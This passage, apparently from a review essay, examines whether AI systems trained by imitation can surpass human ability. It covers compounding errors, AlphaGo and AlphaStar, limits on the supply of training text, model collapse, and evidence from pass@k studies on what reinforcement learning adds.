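J(imitator) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

The reasoning, as *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) lays it out, starts from the first mistake. It happens at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the imitator is completely lost from then on, it loses that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. Adding this up over every possible t gives a cost that grows with the square of T for as long as ε is small. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected losses are:

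| Steps in the task | Steps lost if the imitator never recovers | Steps lost if each mistake costs one step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 70.5 | 0.4 |

Much therefore depends on whether the imitator can recover from its mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) proposed a method called DAgger for teaching it to do so. The imitator acts, the demonstrator labels each situation it reached with the action they would have taken, and the imitator trains on these labels along with the old data. Its total error then grows only in proportion to T, provided that a demonstrator could recover from any single mistake. DeepSeek's last training stage uses a similar method, with the specialist models as demonstrators.

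Later work made the problem look less severe for language models. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no method can avoid the quadratic growth without further assumptions. Foster and colleagues assume that the imitator uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do, so that what it learns from one step helps with the others. Under their conditions, and with the log-probability loss that language models use, the performance gap between the imitator and a demonstrator who always acts the same way in a given situation grows at most in proportion to T. They also trained imitators of a simulated walking robot and of an Atari player, which fell no further behind on longer tasks. A small test on text generation gave broadly the same result, though the researchers call it more nuanced.

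### LeCun's argument about generated text

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a related and better-known argument about language models in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard. He let e be the probability that any one token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. His slide called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

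Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that an error rate of 1% would halve the chance of a correct answer about every 70 tokens, and a rate of 0.1% would halve it about every 700. Halving the error rate only doubles the length of answer a model can manage. Miranda accepts the algebra but lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

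The third assumption matters most. A commenter in the discussion of *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objected that a model reasoning in text can write down a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. Miranda suggests modelling this with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of returning. Suppose that at each token, a model on track has a 0.001 probability of going off, and a model off track has a 0.01 probability of getting back. In the long run it will be on track about 91% of the time. Without recovery, its chance of still being on track after 5,000 tokens would be under 1%. Miranda proposes testing whether real systems, especially those that use an automatic checker, fit better with or without recovery, but reports no results.

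Recovering from an error helps only if the final result is what counts. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a formal version of the decline by measuring how far a text departs from a reference text, assuming that later tokens never undo an earlier error. This assumption is reasonable for copying out a long number. But when writing a proof or a program, a model can delete a faulty step and write another, so the assumption takes for granted the point in dispute.

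The assumption that errors are independent also fails, and models can do better or worse than it predicts. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) notes that taking a vote among several answers from the same model often improves accuracy, which would be hard to explain if all long answers failed. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) describes repetitive tasks on which accuracy drops sharply somewhere between 10 and 300 items, with errors accumulating faster than independence predicts. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) suggests this could happen if each error left in the text makes later ones more likely, but nobody has fitted its illustrative equation to data.

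In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) explain more specifically why models fail at tasks such as long arithmetic. They argue that small inaccuracies build up in the attention mechanism, the part of the network that draws information from earlier text, until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their two-parameter formula closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, with some deviations. They also found ways to write prompts that reduce the errors. Errors therefore do compound in current architectures, at least when a model must carry out many similar operations exactly.

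Compounding errors have not prevented language models from completing long tasks in general, so the evidence counts against LeCun's argument that these errors limit token-by-token generation. By 2026, models complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person hours, and they still write one token at a time. If a model succeeds half the time on a task that takes 50,000 tokens, LeCun's formula implies an average of one fatal error per 72,000 tokens or so. Models make visible mistakes far more often than that, so they must be recovering from most of them.

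It is less clear whether this holds for pure imitation. The models that complete these tasks have also been trained with reinforcement learning, which exposes them to their own mistakes, and they often use tools that show when a program fails. Finished human writing, like Pomerleau's driving data, contains few examples of recovery from mistakes, because writers usually remove their mistakes before publishing. To find out how much of the improvement comes from imitation, researchers would have to measure how the success rate of models trained only on human text and demonstrations changes as tasks get longer.

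## What do game-playing programs show about learning from human play?

Games allow a fairly direct test of imitation, because researchers can train one program on human games and another without them, then have the two play each other. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind did this for Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory. The published results for its AlphaGo programs support only part of the claim people often cite them for, that human examples give a system a fast start but limit it later. DeepMind's later work on the video game StarCraft II counts against the rest of that claim.

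### AlphaGo began with imitation

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how the first AlphaGo was built in stages, starting with behavioural cloning. A neural network was trained to predict the next move in 160,000 games between strong players on an online Go server. On positions it hadn't seen before, it picked the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

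The network played worse than the people in those games, who held ranks of 6 to 9 dan on the server. Without looking ahead, it earned a rating of 1517, between a program ranked 2 dan (1298) and one ranked 6 dan (1888). On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead should win about 75% of games. In contrast, Zhang and colleagues' models outperformed the weak chess players they imitated. A likely reason for the difference is that strong players work out long sequences of moves in their heads, while the network had to produce each move in a single pass.

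The Maia chess networks, each trained to imitate players of one rating, may fit the same pattern. A commenter under *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* believed that the weaker Maia networks play much better than the people they learned from, but gave no measurements. Another commenter said that training on good chess moves doesn't produce human-level play unless developers add something like reinforcement learning. If both are right, imitation can remove careless blunders but can't replace calculation.

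In the second stage, DeepMind's researchers copied the imitator and had the copy play about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself. Training made the network more likely to repeat moves from games it won and less likely to repeat moves from games it lost. This stage took a day, compared with three weeks for the imitation stage on the same number of processors. The new network beat the imitator in more than 80% of their games.

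Self-play also supplied data that the human records could not. The researchers trained a network to estimate who would win from a given position. When they trained it on the human games, it memorized the results, and its error on new games was about twice its error on the training games. Training it instead on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, almost eliminated this gap.

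The finished program combined these networks with a search that tried out promising moves and estimated where they would lead. The imitator was better at suggesting moves for the search than the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people consider a variety of good moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. They therefore kept the imitator to suggest moves and used self-play for judging positions. This program beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

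### AlphaGo Zero learned without human games

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and knew only the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a cycle with three steps:

1. The program plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move. The search usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone.
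2. Training adjusts the network to match the search's move probabilities and to predict who won the game.
3. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which makes those searches stronger too.

The move-prediction part of the loss has the same form as in imitation learning. Training minimizes the sum of −π(a) log p(a) over all moves, where π(a) is the probability the search gives to move a and p(a) is the probability the network gives it. The network still learns by imitation, but it imitates the program's own search, which improves as the network does, unlike a fixed collection of human games.

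For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict human moves in the online server's games. It correctly predicted professional players' moves 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. Although the self-taught program was worse at predicting human moves, it was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of starting its own training.

AlphaGo Zero still had much in common with human players. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so a program that agrees with professionals half the time has rediscovered much of what people know. AlphaGo Zero found several standard corner sequences by itself, then came to prefer variations that nobody had known. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that people learn as beginners, only late in its training.

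This experiment compared imitation alone with self-play alone, and the human examples came from amateurs. AlphaGo Master gives better evidence about combining the two. It used the same network design and self-play method as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept some hand-designed inputs.

| Program | How it learned | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
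| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then the newer self-play method | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | Self-play only | 5,185 |

Master, a version of AlphaGo first trained on human games, beat top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games did not keep it near human level. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, beat Master 89–11. AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 Elo points above the version that beat Lee Sedol, and Master had already gained 1,119 of those points. The remaining 327 may have come from dropping the human games, but AlphaGo Zero also dropped Master's hand-designed inputs, and "Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" does not separate the two effects.

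### StarCraft II needed human examples

In StarCraft II, players gather resources and command armies in real time while seeing only part of the map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* estimates that a player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game takes thousands of steps. The paper's program, AlphaStar, first learned by imitating recorded human games, which placed it above 84% of ranked players. It then trained for 44 days against many past and present versions of itself, which raised it above 99.8% of ranked players.

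The researchers explain why self-play from scratch is so hard here. For example, a program may have learned to fight with ground units. Building aircraft could be a better strategy, but it requires a precise sequence of actions followed by skilful flying. If the program tries aircraft at random, it will build and fly them badly and lose, so training will steer it back to ground units. Human games already contain the whole strategy, so a program can learn it from them.

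AlphaStar used those games in three ways. Its weights came from the imitator, it paid a penalty during reinforcement learning for straying from the imitator's probabilities, and in some games it earned a reward for following a strategy taken from a human game. In a simplified version of the game, the researchers measured how much each of these helped:

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
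| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for straying | 1,400 |
| The same, with the reward for human strategies | 1,540 |

Zero on this scale is the rating of a program that never acts, so self-play without human data achieved very little. Reinforcement learning that started from the imitator added only 84 points without the penalty, but far more when the penalty kept the program close to human play throughout. These runs were limited to one map, one match-up and 10 billion steps, so they don't rule out that self-play alone would succeed with much more computing power or a better method of exploration.

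### The lessons people draw

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, say the program is strong because it is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The computer scientist Satinder Singh similarly suggested, in a commentary quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), that systems based on reinforcement learning can do much better than those that rely on human expertise. On this view, human examples save time early on but later limit how well a program can play, and self-play removes that limit.

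AlphaStar and Master support the view that imitation and reinforcement learning work well together. Both started by learning from human games, and further training made them far better than imitation had. In these experiments, imitation limited performance only when no further training followed it. Go also shows that a system can sometimes learn without any human examples, so restricting models that learn from human text might not delay superintelligence.

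### How far other work resembles a game

Silver and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero's method applies most directly to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden. They gave the program the exact rules, which let it simulate the result of any sequence of moves, and a scoring method that worked for any final position. Even in Go, they had to choose the scoring method carefully, because the scoring rules people use aren't well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries.

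AlphaGo Zero could practise almost without limit because the rules of Go allowed it to simulate games exactly and determine who had won. It played 4.9 million games in three days. At roughly 150 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, it ran more than a trillion simulations. By contrast, someone founding a company gets one attempt, which takes years, and may never find out whether another strategy would have worked better. Experts can also disagree for decades about whether a new scientific theory is an improvement.

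Another advantage of self-play is that the opponent is always about as good as the learner. The learner therefore wins some games and loses others, so the results are informative at every skill level. A program that could only attempt unsolved problems in mathematics would probably fail every time, and there would be no successes for training to reinforce.

Programming and formal proofs are more like games because their results can be checked automatically, but a proof checker doesn't measure whether a theorem is worth proving. Even in StarCraft II, which had exact rules, a simulator and a clear winner, self-play from scratch failed within the researchers' budget. In fields that lack these features, human examples are probably even more valuable at the start, and it is also harder to train a system to outperform the people who provided them.

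### Byrnes's comparison with AlphaZero

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes likens the new paradigm he expects to AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, which learns from scratch. He uses this comparison to predict that most of the research effort will go into reaching human-level understanding, and that getting from there to superintelligence will take only trivial extra research and more training time.

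AlphaGo Zero's training record gives some idea of the timing:

| Training time | Level of play |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | Captures stones greedily, like a human beginner |
| 19 hours | Shows the fundamentals of strategy |
| 36 hours | Outperforms the program that beat Lee Sedol |
| 72 hours | Beats that program 100–0 |

The program went from beginner to better than a champion in at most 33 hours, and another 36 hours made it overwhelmingly stronger. Silver and colleagues describe the learning as smooth throughout. Measured in hours of training, the program did not climb slowly to human level and then suddenly leap past it.

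AlphaZero's training curves compare it only with other programs, so they don't show when it passed human level. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours. Stockfish was already far better than any person, so AlphaZero must have passed human level sooner. The full training run was more than twice as long, and after it AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72. That is a lead of only about 100 Elo points, although according to the paper, frequent draws compress the ratings in chess.

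Byrnes's claim is mainly about research effort. AlphaGo Zero fits it well, because researchers didn't have to invent anything between the third and seventy-second hours of training. The earlier AlphaGo programs fit it less well, because DeepMind took 15 months to get from beating Fan Hui to beating top professionals 60–0 and redesigned both the network and the training method in that time. Byrnes's prediction therefore assumes that researchers will already have the right algorithm when the system reaches human level.

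It also assumes that progress won't take more time and money above that level. In Go, counting the score takes the same work however good the players are. In science, a system that has learned everything in the textbooks would need new experiments to test its ideas, which take time and money. Byrnes can answer that people manage without a simulator or an exact score. His example is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without a grammatical language to copy. He also expects future systems to run faster than brains and to share what they learn among many copies. Those advantages would speed up thinking much more than they would speed up a clinical trial, so the pace beyond human level may depend on how much a system can work out without waiting for real-world results.

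## Is there enough human data, and what does it leave out?

AlphaGo Zero could generate as many training games as it needed, but language models start from a limited supply of text that people wrote. The best-known estimate of that supply comes from the research group Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens and projects that language models will use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

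### How much text there is

The researchers started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, that comes to roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their full calculation, which allows for uncertainty in every figure, gives 510 trillion. The total depends heavily on what one counts:

| Source | Tokens (trillions) | 95% interval |
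|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, the public archive behind most open training sets | 130 | 100–260 |
| Web pages that search engines index | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| The whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |

Much of this text is of little use for training. Villalobos and colleagues judged from filtering experiments that, after removing duplicates, developers could train on 10% to 40% of web text without losing much performance. They then multiplied that amount by three to five, because a model can train on the same text more than once. The 300 trillion tokens therefore include many repeats, and perhaps 50 to 200 trillion of them are distinct.

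Training sets had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and by 2024 the largest held around 10 trillion tokens. The researchers expected training sets to match the supply of human text in 2028. This could happen a year earlier because developers often train a model on more text than its size calls for, which makes it cheaper to run. The group's earlier paper, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported Elon Musk's claim that it had run out in 2024.

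Since then, the published figures have fallen behind the projection. Epoch AI lists 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3 in April 2024 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 a year later. Growth of 2.4 times a year from Llama 3 would have reached about 86 trillion by April 2026, but the larger DeepSeek-V4 model used 33 trillion. The same list gives 150 trillion for one OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, but only 23 trillion for the smaller version released the same day, so the larger number deserves little weight. The companies with the strongest models don't publish exact counts, and their counts may still be growing.

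A shortage of text has not stopped AI progress so far. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that limited data is already somewhat reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept overall progress on pace in 2025.

### Stretching the supply

The simplest remedy is to train on the same text several times. In experiments that Villalobos and colleagues cite, repeating text or adding computer code could make up for losing as much as 75% of the text. The benefit shrinks with each pass, and the same experiments suggest that repetition can make a text worth at most 3 to 15 times its size.

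Private text is plentiful but hard to use. Social platforms and messaging apps each hold something like a quadrillion tokens, which would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half. Training on people's messages would be a grave breach of privacy, and competing companies own the collections. Developers have instead paid for access to published material. Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* describes deals worth millions of dollars in which companies such as OpenAI and Google license material from publishers and platforms.

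Paying people to write more ordinary text would hardly help. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers therefore pay for higher-quality data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, puts the annual revenue of two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each, and believes that most of it comes from the large AI developers. The money goes to doctors, scientists and other experts, who write questions, answers and the reasoning that connects them. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations.

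Some of this material records people using computers. Millidge says developers collect many step-by-step records of people doing common tasks, and also build copies of well-known websites for models to practise on. Training on the records is behavioural cloning, which is a form of imitation, as is training on repeated text, licensed text and expert answers. Practice on the copied websites is reinforcement learning.

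### Text written by models

Models can produce far more text than anyone could buy. By 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day. The worry is that training on such text could make later models worse, a problem known as model collapse.

Ilia Shumailov and co-authors gave the best-known demonstration in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated this for several generations. The output became more uniform and less like anything a person would write. Rare things disappear first. Suppose one article in 10,000 mentions a certain bird, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 10,000 new articles. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the bird, in which case no later model can learn that it exists. Other errors also accumulate, because each model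 learns its predecessor's mistakes as if they were features of human writing.

The bird disappears only because the new articles replace the old ones. If developers keep the human articles and add the generated ones, every later model still trains on some articles that mention the bird. Matthias Gerstgrasser and co-authors compared the two procedures in 2024 and found that errors kept growing when generated data replaced the original data, but not when it was added. Shumailov's group had also found much less damage when it kept a tenth of the original text. Developers have no reason to discard their human text, so severe model collapse is unlikely. New text from the web could still cause a milder version, because it is increasingly hard to tell whether a person or a model wrote it.

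How much generated text adds is less clear. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues called the evidence mixed, noting that some studies found diminishing or even negative returns from repeated training on model output. K2-Horizon has since been pretrained on about two-thirds synthetic tokens without collapsing. According to a commenter under *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), the developers of Kimi K2, a different model, found that having a model rephrase texts about mathematics and general knowledge worked better than repeating them. But Forethought reports that with current methods, purely synthetic data still often does worse than a mixture that includes human text.

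A model that rephrases a chemistry article can make it easier to learn from, but can't add a fact about chemistry that the model didn't have. A second model trained on the result is still imitating people, though indirectly. Generated text can go further when something other than a model checks it. Villalobos and colleagues mention AlphaGeometry, which learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data. They think models will probably have to learn from real-world experiments at some point to surpass human knowledge about the world.

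### What people don't write down

Even an unlimited supply of finished documents would leave out much of how people work. Forethought gives the example of a company that has many completed financial models in Excel but no record of how anyone built them. Similarly, AI research has produced abundant code but little data on how researchers judge which experiments are promising.

Failed attempts are mostly missing from the data too. A mathematician may spend weeks on approaches that don't work and then publish only the one that did. A model trained on the published paper gets no practice in noticing when an approach is failing.

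Recording the work itself would recover some of this. A machine can imitate a skill that people can't explain, as Pomerleau's van showed. A recording of an accountant's screen could work as the van's camera images did, because most of what the accountant responds to is on the screen. Screen recordings would work less well for a manager whose decisions depend on conversations from last year, because the imitator would have less information than the manager, as in Cunningham's model.

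Experts can also say what they are thinking as they work. If 10,000 of them did so full-time for a year, about 2,000 hours each, at 150 words a minute, they would produce 180 billion words, less than 1% of Qwen3's training set. At $100 an hour, this would cost $2 billion. So developers can afford to record the process in many professions, but the recordings would still be a small part of the data. Their value depends on how widely a model can apply what it learns from them. Forethought notes that skills learned through reinforcement learning still seem to carry over to other tasks only to a limited extent. If that doesn't change, developers may have to construct data for most parts of a job as varied as AI research.

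Byrnes doubts that records of the process would be enough even then. In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he imagines a model trained on the diaries of 1,000 people who each spend a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. He expects the model to learn category theory, along with the usual beginners' misconceptions, but not the general process people use to make sense of an unfamiliar subject. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction. A test would need diaries of people learning many different subjects, so that the process of learning was the main thing the diaries had in common.

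Filtering, expert demonstrations and recordings can raise the quality of training data only to the level of the best people, a limit that Forethought calls the "human-quality ceiling". To reach superintelligence, AI systems would have to make better examples themselves, for instance by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training on the result. They would also have no existing material about techniques they had just invented, whereas today's models understand the Transformer, the network design that nearly all of them use, because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. Forethought expects both problems to slow progress without stopping it, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. That seems right for software, but less so for fields where checking an answer takes years.

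### How much of the progress came from better data

Researchers often measure progress in AI methods by how much less computing power a newer method needs to reach the same performance. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the computing power needed halved every 5 to 14 months. This is usually called algorithmic progress, although the term tends to cover every source of improvement except added computing power, including data.

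Millidge thinks much of it is progress in data. He points out that Qwen3 has practically the same design and training setup as Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, but performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to a training set that is larger and much closer to the tasks people test. Llama 2 would probably do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on those. Millidge says he is relying on experience and has no detailed evidence. He proposed testing the idea by training old and new designs on old and new data, using the same computing power each time.

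Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that paired each of seven published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with each of seven public text collections from the same years, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for moving from the oldest recipe to the newest. Changing both at once improved efficiency by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 per year, rather than the 44 expected from multiplying the two gains, so the gains overlap.

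This is the most direct evidence for Millidge's claim, but the models were tiny. The largest training runs used about one thirty-thousandth of the computing power that went into GPT-3. Small models have little capacity to spare, so careful data selection may help them more than it helps large ones. The experimenters also stress that many newer designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment at this scale can't measure.

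Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion from nanochat, a small model that Andrej Karpathy trained for $73 to match GPT-2, which had cost about $43,000. To explain the 600-fold saving, Byrnes suggests a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from code tuned to the hardware, and 8 from better data. He chose these factors so that they would multiply to 600, and he says he has no experience training language models.

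The main evidence against a large role for data comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which tries to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The innovations tested in small models accounted for less than a factor of 10, and the paper attributes most of the total to a few changes whose benefits grow with computing power. However, the 22,000-fold estimate is based on how well models predict a fixed body of text, and better training data helps much less with that than with answering questions or writing programs. A few design changes may therefore explain most of the improvement in prediction, even if better data explains much of the improvement on practical tasks.

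Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also gives weight to both explanations but leaves open whether either fully fits the evidence. Some studies that tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data still found very fast progress. However, models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data.

Byrnes cites Millidge's post to support his view that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, but the post supports that view only in part. Millidge counts practice environments and synthetic problems as data, though these aren't simply records of what people did. He also names the switch to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as one of the few algorithmic changes that made a large difference. A commenter on Byrnes's post made the related point that AlphaGo Zero's self-play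 games were also data, but existed only because of a better algorithm.

The podcast's experiment is closer to the evidence Byrnes needs, because nearly all of its datasets were selected from the same human-written web. It supports the claim that better-chosen human text drove much of the progress in pretraining up to 2025. But choosing better text from a fixed supply can improve models only so much, and the experimenters say that many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning.

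## Does reinforcement learning take models beyond what they learned by imitation?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has greatly improved language models' performance in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about how much of that ability is new. In most published tests on open models, this training mainly made models reliable at problems the base model could already solve occasionally. Researchers have reported gains beyond that in some experiments, usually with longer training or a little outside help.

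### How a reward changes the model

The basic cycle, as *ReSyn* (2026) describes it, has three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write the correct answers and less likely to write the wrong ones.

Nobody shows the model a worked solution. It has to produce one itself before training can make that solution more likely.

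The most common version, GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, r̄ the group's average reward and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then the push on answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

with a tiny constant added to σ to avoid dividing by zero. For groups of eight answers, this gives:

| Correct answers | Push on each correct answer | Push on each wrong answer |
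|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | none to push | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none to push |

Training reinforces a rare success most strongly, but it reinforces nothing in a group of attempts that all fail. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out that the model therefore learns nothing from the hardest problems, which are the ones it most needs to learn from. With groups of eight attempts, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail every attempt in 92% of groups, so it learns slowly. If it solves the problem once in a trillion attempts, it will in practice never start learning.

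Byrnes's partly made-up figures for a hard proof illustrate how much reinforcement learning depends on imitation. If pretraining raises the chance of a correct proof from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 0.1%, about one in 63 groups of 16 attempts will contain a success. Without pretraining, no amount of computing power would find one. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards are especially rare when a model hasn't met a field or style of reasoning before. Reinforcement learning therefore has especially little to learn from in areas missing from the human data.

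During training, a model can still become able to solve problems that it almost never solved at first. Suppose a problem takes four steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, so it solves the problem about once in 10,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 50%, the model will solve it about once in 16 attempts, which is often enough for training to reinforce the correct solutions. AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way through self-play. Whether language models do so in practice has to be tested by experiment.

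### Counting what a model can solve

To find out whether training has made new problems solvable, researchers give a model many attempts at each one. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%, chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 independent attempts. Researchers don't know the exact success rate, so they usually generate n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible sets of k answers that include at least one correct answer. That share is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n.

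Training can raise the score for one attempt while lowering the score for 256. Take a test with two problems:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96.2% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve a problem that it could solve before.

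### Base models given many attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found roughly this pattern in real models by comparing base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The problems ranged from school arithmetic to the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. For programming and questions about images, they started from models that developers had already fine-tuned.

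The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The programming results were nearly the same, although in one part of the benchmark the trained model solved a problem that its base model had missed.

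The researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others as training went on:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
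| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 training steps. After that, the model kept getting better at the problems it was practising on, while the range of problems it could solve shrank. The loss is fairly small and doesn't appear everywhere. On MATH500, an easier set of problems, models trained with each of the six reinforcement-learning algorithms the researchers compared solved slightly more problems than the base model when given 256 attempts at each problem.

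A model given 256 attempts at a problem with a short numerical answer could easily guess the answer correctly in one of them. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On the school arithmetic set, the base model had found at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 problems they checked. Guessing is even less of a concern in programming, since it is almost impossible to pass every test by luck.

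They also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's answers. It was high, so the base model could easily have written those answers itself. This check covered only two AIME problems, with 16 answers each, and is much weaker evidence than the counts of solved problems.

Part of the narrowing seems to happen because a model that has found one rewarded method stops trying others. But raising the trained model's temperature until its answers varied as much as the base model's closed only some of the gap. Yue and colleagues suggest a deeper cause. Random moves in Go still produce a winner, but random tokens almost never form an answer, so a language model must stay close to what it learned in pretraining to earn any reward. This keeps it from finding methods far from that starting point.

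By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the written reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Here imitation expanded what a model could do and reinforcement learning did not. However, R1's own methods could have come from its reinforcement learning or from its much larger base model.

### Similar gains without the training

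If reinforcement learning mostly makes good answers more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model should have much the same effect. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Their method favours answers that are probable as a whole, unlike a low temperature, which favours the most probable next token.

Lowering the temperature and squaring the probabilities of complete answers can favour different opening words. Suppose one opening word leads to a single complete answer with probability 0.4, and another leads to three different answers with probability 0.2 each. A low temperature favours the second word, because its total probability is 0.6. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers gives the first word 0.16 and the second 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so this method favours the first word, which leads to the most probable answer.

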